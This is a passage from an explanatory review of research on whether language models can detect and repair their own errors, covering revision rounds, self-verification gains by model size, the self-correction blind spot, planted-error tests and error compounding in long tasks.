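Larger models showed no clear advantage when given more rounds of revision. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* gave six models up to five rounds to revise their answers to open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One set of questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other tested whether models repeat common misconceptions. Only Qwen2.5 was tested in two sizes, and the table shows the accuracy (%) of both with the simplest prompt.

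| Task | Size | First answer | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, own words | 3B | 20.0 | 20.8 | 21.7 |
| | 14B | 37.5 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Pronouns, from a list | 3B | 31.7 | 25.8 | 31.7 |
| | 14B | 47.5 | 48.3 | 50.8 |
| Misconceptions, own words | 3B | 81.1 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| | 14B | 84.2 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Misconceptions, from a list | 3B | 61.1 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| | 14B | 77.9 | 76.8 | 78.9 |

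In most cases, accuracy rose and fell by a few points and ended close to where it started. The accuracies are consistent with 120 questions about pronouns and 95 about misconceptions, so a change of one or two points would be one or two answers.

The exception is the test in which the models answered questions about misconceptions in their own words. The 3B model fell 12.6 points, while the 14B model finished with the same score it started with. This gap depended on the prompt, so it may not show that larger models resist harmful revision. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the 3B model lost 3.2 points over five rounds and the 14B model lost 4.2. With a third prompting method, both lost 7.4.

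### Choosing among answers

The clearest relationship between size and self-checking comes from a test without any revision. In *Mind the Gap*, each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The researchers then discarded the answers with low ratings and measured how much more accurate the remaining ones were. A model only has to recognise good answers among those it has already written, so it can do well on this test without being able to repair an error, and it can't spoil a right answer by rewriting it.

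The researchers measured the gain in points and as a share of the possible gain, averaged over questions. They tested two main ways of judging an answer. In one, the model wrote a brief justification and a score from 1 to 10. In the other, it labelled the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" without an explanation, and they used the probability of "Correct" as the rating. These are the GSM8K results for the Qwen-1.5 family, all in percent except the gain in points.

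| Size | Accuracy of all answers | Gain with scores (points) | Share of possible gain, scores | Share of possible gain, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 | −15.5 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 | −6.7 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 18.7 |

When the models gave scores, larger ones generally achieved a larger share of the possible gain. The researchers suggest that this share grows in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training computation, so each doubling would add about the same amount. However, the gain in points hardly grew beyond 4B parameters. When the models gave labels, there was no steady trend with size, and the 14B model's selection was worse than choosing at random.

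Another experiment, in which models judged one another's answers, helps explain why the gain in points stayed so flat. Larger judges achieved larger gains on the same set of answers, but any given judge achieved smaller gains on answers from larger models, whose errors were harder to detect. A larger model checking its own work is a better judge but also makes subtler errors, so the two effects partly cancel out.

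These results come from base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chat assistants. When the researchers repeated the test on chat models, the trend held for Llama-2, with only three sizes, but disappeared for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. The trend therefore may not hold for the models people use, or for the chat models in the second-pass tests by Yang and colleagues.

### Whether there is a minimum size

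*Mind the Gap* concludes that small models cannot improve by checking their own answers. Its examples are Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, and Llama-2 with 7 billion. The paper's table supports this only for the Qwen-1.5 model, which had a negative gain in six of eight tests with different judging methods and cut-offs. Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gain in seven of the eight, up to 4.6 points, and Llama-2 7B had no negative gains. Most of these two models' gains were below one point when they had to explain their judgements, so the evidence suggests only that small models are weak judges.

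The size at which checking starts to help also depends on the task. A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check, because no number may repeat within a row, column or block. Yet in tests on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from selecting among their answers. But selection raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%.

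Even at 70 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Llama-3 both became slightly less accurate after selection. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that models had seen many checks of math solutions in their training text but few of Sudoku grids, so only models with strong general reasoning could check the grids. On trivia questions, where checking an answer requires the same fact as giving it, Qwen-2 models of all four sizes gained less than one point.

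*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* also found a difference between very small and medium-sized models, but its experiment involved training them. The researchers used puzzles in which the solver must work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. A Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. The researchers kept the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed and trained the model to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected.

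The 1B model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4B model improved from 31.0% to 40.7%. The researchers suggest that a model needs an initial accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its correct judgements outweigh its mistakes. That threshold can't be a general rule, since Qwen-2 72B gained 17 points on Sudoku from an initial accuracy below 9%. Even for these puzzles it is a rough estimate, because they tested no model between 1B and 4B.

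Letting the model revise its solutions after each judgement helped the larger Gemma models more. After training on the results, the 4B model reached 42.2% accuracy, compared with 53.3% when the true answers provided the judgements. The 12B model reached 52.8%, close to its 53.6% with the true answers. The small models tend to spoil correct solutions during revision, which would make the resulting training examples less useful. These accuracies were measured after retraining, so they don't show how much a single second pass would have improved the original answers.

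## Tests that separate finding a mistake from repairing it

To correct a wrong answer, a model may have to detect that there is a mistake, locate where the reasoning went wrong, and repair it from there. Second-pass tests record only the end result. A fix rate of 20% could come from a model that notices one error in five and repairs every error it notices, or from a model that notices every error and repairs a fifth of them. If repair is the limiting step, stronger models could therefore get better at detection without raising their fix rate.

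A model can repair an answer by solving the problem again, without detecting or locating the mistake, so researchers have to test detection with a separate prompt.

### Whether stronger models repair fewer of their errors

The claim that stronger models correct themselves less comes mainly from *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026). Li gave 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K to DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku at temperature 0, then returned each model's wrong solutions to it in four tests. In the first, the model judged whether the solution was correct. In the second, it was told to verify the solution and correct any errors. The third added the model's own hint about where the error was. In the last, the model checked and re-solved the problem for up to three rounds.

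| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Detected as wrong | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Repaired in one pass | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Repaired with the model's own hint | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Repaired within three rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |

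DeepSeek-Chat was by far the most accurate model, but it repaired the smallest share of its errors in one pass. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox.

The evidence for this pattern is thin, because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors. The 95% confidence interval for its fix rate runs from 6% to 35%, which contains GPT-3.5's entire interval of 20% to 34%. If the two models had the same underlying fix rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. The three models also come from three different laboratories, so the gap could reflect any difference in their training. Yang and colleagues' comparisons within model families show no such pattern, since the larger model had the higher fix rate in 10 of 18 cases. Some of the strongest models of 2026 also have high fix rates, such as GPT-6 Astra's two thirds on the simulator problems.

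Li did not measure how many right answers each model changed to wrong ones, so the results don't show whether the second pass raised or lowered accuracy. DeepSeek-Chat's five repairs added 1 percentage point, so its accuracy would have fallen overall if it had spoiled more than 5 of its 470 right answers (1.1%). GPT-3.5 could have spoiled up to 45 of its 332 right answers (13.6%) without an overall loss, mostly because its first accuracy was lower.

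The detection rates also need caution because the models judged only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a general tendency to call solutions incorrect, and Claude 3 Haiku's 10% a tendency to approve them. Claude 3 Haiku's results still confirm that a model can repair errors it doesn't recognise. It called only 15 of its wrong solutions incorrect but repaired 43, so it had approved at least 28 of the repaired solutions in the detection test.

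Li concludes that hints about the error's location hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired 8 errors with hints and only 5 without. The models also wrote the hints themselves, so the test doesn't measure the effect of accurate hints. The large gains over three rounds may overstate the models' ability, because Li defines the result as the highest correction rate reached over the rounds. If a problem counted as repaired whenever any round produced the right answer, the scoring used the known correct answer to pick the best of several attempts.

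### The error depth hypothesis

Li attributes the paradox to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. Shallow errors are arithmetic slips, which a model can fix by redoing the sum, while deep errors are misreadings of the problem or flaws in the logic, which may require a new approach. By Li's count, calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, 37% of Claude 3 Haiku's and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

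The models sorted these errors into types, and a model that can't identify what is wrong with a solution is unlikely to classify the mistake reliably. Claude 3 Haiku classified its own errors even though it had approved 90% of the same solutions. DeepSeek-Chat's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% can't come from 30 errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44% or 22%. They match four, three and two errors out of nine, so the evidence that the strongest model's errors are deep may come from seven examples.

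The figures for the other two models don't fit the hypothesis well. Calculation errors made up a much smaller share of Claude 3 Haiku's errors than of GPT-3.5's, so Claude 3 Haiku should have had a lower fix rate, but its fix rate was slightly higher. A more direct test would compare how often a single model repairs its calculation errors with how often it repairs its set-up errors, but Li doesn't report this.

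Even if the hypothesis is true, stronger models are not necessarily worse at repairing errors. The invented figures below reproduce the totals for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Chat.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors repaired | 42 of 120 (35%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Deep errors repaired | 3 of 48 (6%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All errors repaired | 45 of 168 (27%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

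Here the stronger model is better at repairing both kinds of error, but its overall fix rate is lower because most of its errors are deep. Question difficulty could also lower the strongest model's fix rate, even if the types of error didn't differ, because its few errors are on the problems it finds hardest. Any questions with a wrong answer key would also make up a larger share of its errors, and no revision could repair those.

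### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out whether stronger models are worse at repair or just face harder errors, researchers would have to compare models on the same questions. They could ask each model every question many times, keep only the questions that all the models get right about equally often, and have each model revise its own wrong answers to those. A fresh attempt would be about as likely to succeed for every model, so a difference in fix rates would have to come from how they revise.

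The models should also review their right answers, without knowing which ones are right, so that the test measures how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. People would need to classify the errors, and the test should use models of several sizes from one family.

A second version would have every model revise every other model's wrong answers. This would show which models are better at repairing a given error and which models' errors are harder to repair. It could not replace the test on a model's own answers, because models sometimes correct an error in someone else's work that they leave alone in their own, an effect called the self-correction blind spot.

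A study would need about 260 errors from each model, many more than in Li's test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fix rates of 17% and 27%. A model with 94% accuracy would have to attempt more than 4,000 problems to make that many errors, and the GSM8K test set has only about a third of that number.

### Locating mistakes in the same solutions

Researchers have already tested whether different models can detect and locate the same errors. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions for *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). PaLM 2, a Google model from that year, wrote the solutions to five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.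 A program marked most of the solutions to the fifth task, which involves closing sets of brackets in the right order.

The models had to name the step where the first mistake occurred or report that there was none. GPT-4 scored highest, at 52.9%, when it judged one step at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at most 14.8%. Asking the models to judge every step helped them find more mistakes, but it also led them to report more mistakes in solutions that had none.

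In 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran the same benchmark on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*). They compared the results of OpenAI's o3 with those of GPT-4 when a prompt showed it the whole solution at once. GPT-4 had done better on most tasks with other prompts, so the table also gives its best result from Tyen and colleagues' three prompts.

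| Exact location found (%) | GPT-4, whole solution | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 |

When GPT-4 is scored on its best prompt for each task, o3 loses almost all of its advantage at tracking objects but is still far ahead on brackets and arithmetic. GPT-4 also had three worked examples to follow, while o3 had none.

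Size helped within one family too. Across the five tasks, the average for DeepSeek's R1 Qwen models rose from 27% at 1.5 billion parameters to 43% at 7 billion, 54% at 14 billion and 56% at 32 billion. Training for reasoning also helped on word sorting, where the standard version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found 2.8% of the locations and the reasoning version found 50.8%. On arithmetic and object tracking, the two versions were within one percentage point of each other.

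These results are good evidence that newer models are better at finding a given mistake. But every mistake in the benchmark comes from PaLM 2, and the mistakes a current model has to find in its own work may be much harder to spot.

### Repair when the location is known

Tyen and colleagues also tested repair on its own. They gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake in its solution, had it write a different version of that step, and let it continue from there. To check whether the location mattered, they repeated the procedure with a step chosen at random.

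| Wrong answers repaired (%) | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 |

Telling PaLM 2 where its mistake was roughly doubled the number of repairs in most tasks. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes, not repairing them, is the main bottleneck in self-correction. Their results only partly support this, because PaLM 2 still failed to repair more than half of its wrong answers in every task, even when told exactly where it had gone wrong.

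Giving PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake also identified the solutions that needed no change, which protected right answers in a way that an unaided model could not. PaLM 2 still lost some right answers, including 6.7% of those on object tracking, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at the rates of gain and loss on that task, the procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

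### Judging olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with errors from stronger models. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which called for a proof. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics or a related field, marked the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and a solution as right only if every step was right. The published percentages correspond to 42 right solutions and 158 flawed ones.

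Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the steps. A model rejected a solution if it marked any step as wrong. In a separate test, the models had to name the first wrong step.

| Judge | Flawed solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | First wrong step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 14.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 2.4% | 25.9% |
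| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 2.4% | 12.0% |

Weak judges failed mainly by approving almost every step. Pandit and colleagues note that the models that caught the most errors were roughly the ones best at solving hard mathematics problems, so detection appears to improve with capability on this test. Locating the errors was much harder. GPT-5 rejected nearly all the flawed solutions but identified the first wrong step in fewer than two thirds of them. It also rejected one in seven correct solutions, so a model that rewrote everything GPT-5 rejected would risk introducing errors into some correct proofs.

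The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own work. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. It was also worse at catching its own wrong steps than those of the other two models. This may reflect a bias towards its own work, or Gemini's errors may just have been subtle, since GPT-5 also found them the hardest to catch.

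All three judges caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. It was also the weakest solver, with only 4 fully right solutions out of 72, which fits the idea that stronger models make errors that are harder to find. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were harder to catch than GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 produced more fully right solutions.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking is easier than solving, because each model usually judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, since a model that approved all its own steps would get the same share for both. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. A second pass has the same break-even condition if every rejected step gets the right repair, but real repairs often fail.

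Longer reasoning made the judges better. gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 61 at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards both accepting right steps and catching wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 short judgements barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B, probably because it missed the same mistakes each time.

### Whether self-checking pays more in stronger models

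Better detection should help a model choose among its own answers, even if it can't repair them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested this with 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. One model solves a problem and a checker, which may be the same model, accepts or rejects the answer. If the checker rejects it, the solver writes a new answer from scratch. With unlimited attempts, the final accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are right, which gives the measure

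**verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.**

Verifier gain can be low even when the checker's verdicts are usually correct. If a model gets 90% of its answers right and approves them all, 90% of its verdicts are correct, but its verifier gain is zero. In experiments with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

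Models gained least when they checked their own answers, and more accurate models did not gain more. Stronger models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after training for reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems and gained more from checking other families' answers, but gained less from checking their own.

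One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model has already missed the remaining errors in one check, so it may well miss them again. Another possibility is that models favour reasoning like their own. When Lu and colleagues compared pairs of different models, checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

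As in second-pass tests, the gain also depends on how much room there is for improvement. A strong model has little room to improve on its own answers, but most of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker, so they have more room to improve and their errors are probably easier to catch. This could explain some of the contrast between self-checking and checking others, even if strong models had no bias towards their own work.

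The results seem to conflict with *Mind the Gap*, which found that larger base models captured more of the possible gain from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues point out that *Mind the Gap* tested older model families, and they found larger gains from self-checking in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 than in Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. The trend in *Mind the Gap* also disappeared in most of its chat models. Both papers therefore suggest that training after the base stage can change how much a model gains from checking itself.

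### Why finding more errors may not raise accuracy

A model can reject most of its wrong answers and still gain little from revising them. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers, and it got 52 right. Gemini itself and gpt-oss-20b then separately reviewed the same solutions, accepting or rejecting each one and explaining any rejection. For each reviewer, Gemini revised the rejected solutions once.

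| | Self-review | Review by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Rejections that led to a repair | 15% | 43% |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

With self-review, Gemini rejected many more of its wrong answers but repaired fewer. Of the 41 wrong answers it rejected, it repaired 9, left 9 unchanged and replaced 23 with a different wrong answer. It also rejected a third of its right answers, so many of its rejections may not have come from finding a real mistake.

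Those false rejections did little harm only because Gemini usually kept its answer. In 15 of the 18 cases, it gave the same right answer again. In the other three, it changed to a wrong one. In one of these, it changed the correct answer of 17 to 7 in response to a claim in the review that the solution had counted too many circles. If it had changed its answer in all 18 cases, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it started with. A low damage rate may therefore show only that a model rarely changes its answers, even when its reviews are poor.

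The reviewers' effects on accuracy differed less than the 15% and 43% figures suggest, because both are shares of rejections and self-review rejected twice as many answers. Self-review led to fixes for 19% of all the wrong answers, and review by gpt-oss-20b led to fixes for 25%, a difference of three problems. The difference in final accuracy and the 6-point gain from self-review could easily be due to chance, but the 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b and the gap in false rejections are much too large to be.

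However, the set-up may explain some of the gap. Length limits cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, which could have hidden false rejections as well as missed errors. Both reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so Gemini may sometimes have objected that a step was missing when it had written that step earlier.

Tanveer did not compare either kind of review with solving the problems several times. A single solution took 668 tokens on average, and the full procedure took 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with review by gpt-oss-20b. The same number of tokens would have been enough for a majority vote over about three independent solutions in the first case and about five in the second.

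*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) also found that models were weak at repair. Across six self-correction tests on mathematics and science questions, between 65% and 89% of the changed answers were wrong. The paper counts any changed answer as a detection, so it doesn't test whether a model recognised an error. On hard competition problems, 66% of GPT-4.1-nano's changed answers were wrong, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1, which is larger and more accurate. These percentages are based on only 91 and 75 changes, so the test could have missed a real difference of several points.

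Revision can raise accuracy even when most revised answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of all changes were made to answers that were already right. If that holds for the self-correction tests, GPT-4.1 gained accuracy even though two thirds of its changes ended in a wrong answer. But the 2% figure is hard to reconcile with one of their tests of debate between copies of a model, in which Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 42% to 33%. Accuracy can fall only if right answers are replaced with wrong or unreadable ones.

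## Tests with planted errors

Strong and weak models make different errors, so comparing how often they fix their own is not a fair test. Researchers can instead plant errors by writing the beginning of a model's answer with a mistake in it and having the model continue from there. Every model then faces the same mistake, which removes the complication raised by Li's error depth hypothesis. The test can also include more than a thousand errors, even for a model that rarely makes errors on its own.

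Most commercial services don't let a user write part of the model's answer, so nearly all of the results come from open models.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models respond to the same error in two places. In one version, the error is in the model's own answer and the model continues writing. In the other, the error is in the user's message and the model replies to it. If a model corrects the user's error, it evidently has the knowledge to do so, and a lack of knowledge can't explain why it leaves the same error in its own answer. Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

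**blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer ÷ share corrected in the user's message).**

Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 20 of the same errors in its own answers. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A blind spot of zero means the model corrects errors equally often in both places.

Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on three sets of errors, and counted an error as corrected if the model reached the right final answer. The easiest set has trivial mistakes, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The second has school math solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and the third has harder math solutions with errors that a language model actually made. The table shows the average share of errors corrected. The last column gives the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own answer.

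| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's own answer | Own answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School math (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder math (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but did not do so unprompted. "But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait".

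The test may partly measure whether a model keeps writing after an answer that looks complete, which could explain part of the gap. In Tsui's example, the model ended its turn after "The answer is 3". A model replying to a user, by contrast, has to write something, and a model that has just written "Wait" has to continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

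A model with a large blind spot could still correct itself well when asked to review its answer. The review prompt makes the model write a new reply about that answer, so it no longer has the option of stopping.

### Whether size predicts the blind spot

Tsui published both correction rates for all 14 models on the harder math problems. In the table, model sizes are total parameters in billions, and the blind spots are calculated from the two rates.

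| Model | Size | User's message | Own answer | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 71.0% | 45.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 78.6% | 34.8% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 58.0% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 35.9% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 | 77.9% | 19.4% | 75% |
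| Mistral Small | 24 | 49.6% | 1.6% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 70.5% | 25.4% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 71.4% | 9.2% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 57.6% | 14.1% | 76% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 | 65.8% | 5.8% | 91% |

Larger models tended to have smaller blind spots on these problems (rank correlation −0.72). The blind spot averaged 49% for the six models with at least 70 billion parameters and 83% for the eight smaller ones.

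Size predicts the blind spot less well within a family. Qwen2.5 had almost the same blind spot at 7 and 72 billion parameters, but on school math the larger model's was at most 42%, compared with 79% for the smaller one. Qwen3 showed no steady trend on the harder problems. On school math, its 235-billion-parameter model corrected 7% of the errors in its own answers, slightly fewer than the 14-billion-parameter model's 9%. Bigger models usually did better, but differences in training could easily outweigh size.

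A model can also have a small blind spot without being good at correcting errors. Llama-3.3-70B had the smallest blind spot in the table, partly because it corrected so few of the user's errors. It corrected about as many errors in its own answers as Qwen3-14B, whose blind spot was twice as large. With "Wait", Llama-3.3-70B corrected 46.0% of the errors in its own answers, more than it had corrected for the user, so it could correct more errors than its results on the user's errors had suggested.

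Tsui also tested two commercial models from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a newer and stronger model. The improvement came entirely from the math problems. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of the errors in its own answers, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 82.2% of the user's errors and 69.2% of those in its own answers.

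### Missing corrections in training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example conversations. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight public datasets. In the five datasets of ordinary conversations, at least three quarters of the examples contained none of these words. In two large datasets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 of them in one dataset and 170 in the other. Reasoning models write much longer text, which probably explains part of the difference.

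To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections.

| Errors | Own answer, before → after | User's message, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 83% → 9% |
| School math | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97% → 35% |
| Harder math | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 89% → 21% |

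The average blind spot fell by 76%, partly because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets, but also because it corrected far more errors in its own answers. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model probably hadn't just learned more math.

The experiment is good evidence that training causes much of the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that missing corrections are the specific cause, because the examples also taught the model to reason at length before giving a final answer. Models with much more training of this kind had small or even negative blind spots. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B corrected 91.6% of the school math errors in its own answers and 88.9% of those in the user's messages.

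### Unhelpful thoughts in reasoning models

Researchers can also plant text in the reasoning that a reasoning model writes before its answer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted four kinds: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. (This is not the Yang group that measured fix and damage rates.) Their main tests used five of DeepSeek's R1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on math, science and programming questions.

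When the researchers showed the models these texts and asked whether the texts were helpful, larger models were generally more accurate. Large models recognised the irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly. But all the models were poor at recognising reasoning that contained real mistakes, even on questions they could usually solve from scratch.

Models could not always recover from a bad thought they were able to recognise. Planting the same text in their own reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 92% of its original level. When the planted text was a short irrelevant passage, the first tenth of the reasoning for another question, the smallest model performed 1.3 times as well as the largest. Smaller models also tended to do better in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The pattern weakened when the irrelevant passage was longer.

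The researchers read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover from a short irrelevant passage. In 28 of them, it carried on in the style of the planted text. In 29, it rechecked its work at least once, but only its reasoning about the wrong question. Counting phrases such as "let me check" would therefore overstate how well a model monitors itself.

Telling the models to find and correct their mistakes changed accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after wrong reasoning or a full-length passage about the altered question, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. "Wait" worked much better in Tsui's tests, where many of the errors were simpler.

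The advantage of small models is only indirect evidence about self-correction, because a model rarely begins an answer by reasoning about a completely different question. The larger models may have done worse because they are better at continuing whatever text they are given, which usually helps them. Yang, Lee and colleagues found the flat or reversed size trend for irrelevant and misdirecting passages, but did not report it for reasoning with ordinary mistakes, which is closer to what a model has to correct in its own work.

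### Whether errors lead to more errors

In a long task, a model's earlier mistakes remain in the text it reads before each new step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether this makes new mistakes more likely. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

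If a model gets each step right with the same probability *p* and never corrects an error, its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p* to the power *t*. The longest task it can complete with probability *s* is then

**number of steps = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*).**

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. Its accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

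To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding errors lowered it further.

Larger models stayed more accurate over many turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct. But earlier errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large models are better at matching the pattern of the preceding text, even when that pattern is a series of wrong answers.

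Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode did not show this effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. Another is that the test removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn more independently. Removing the earlier history also helped models without reasoning training, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

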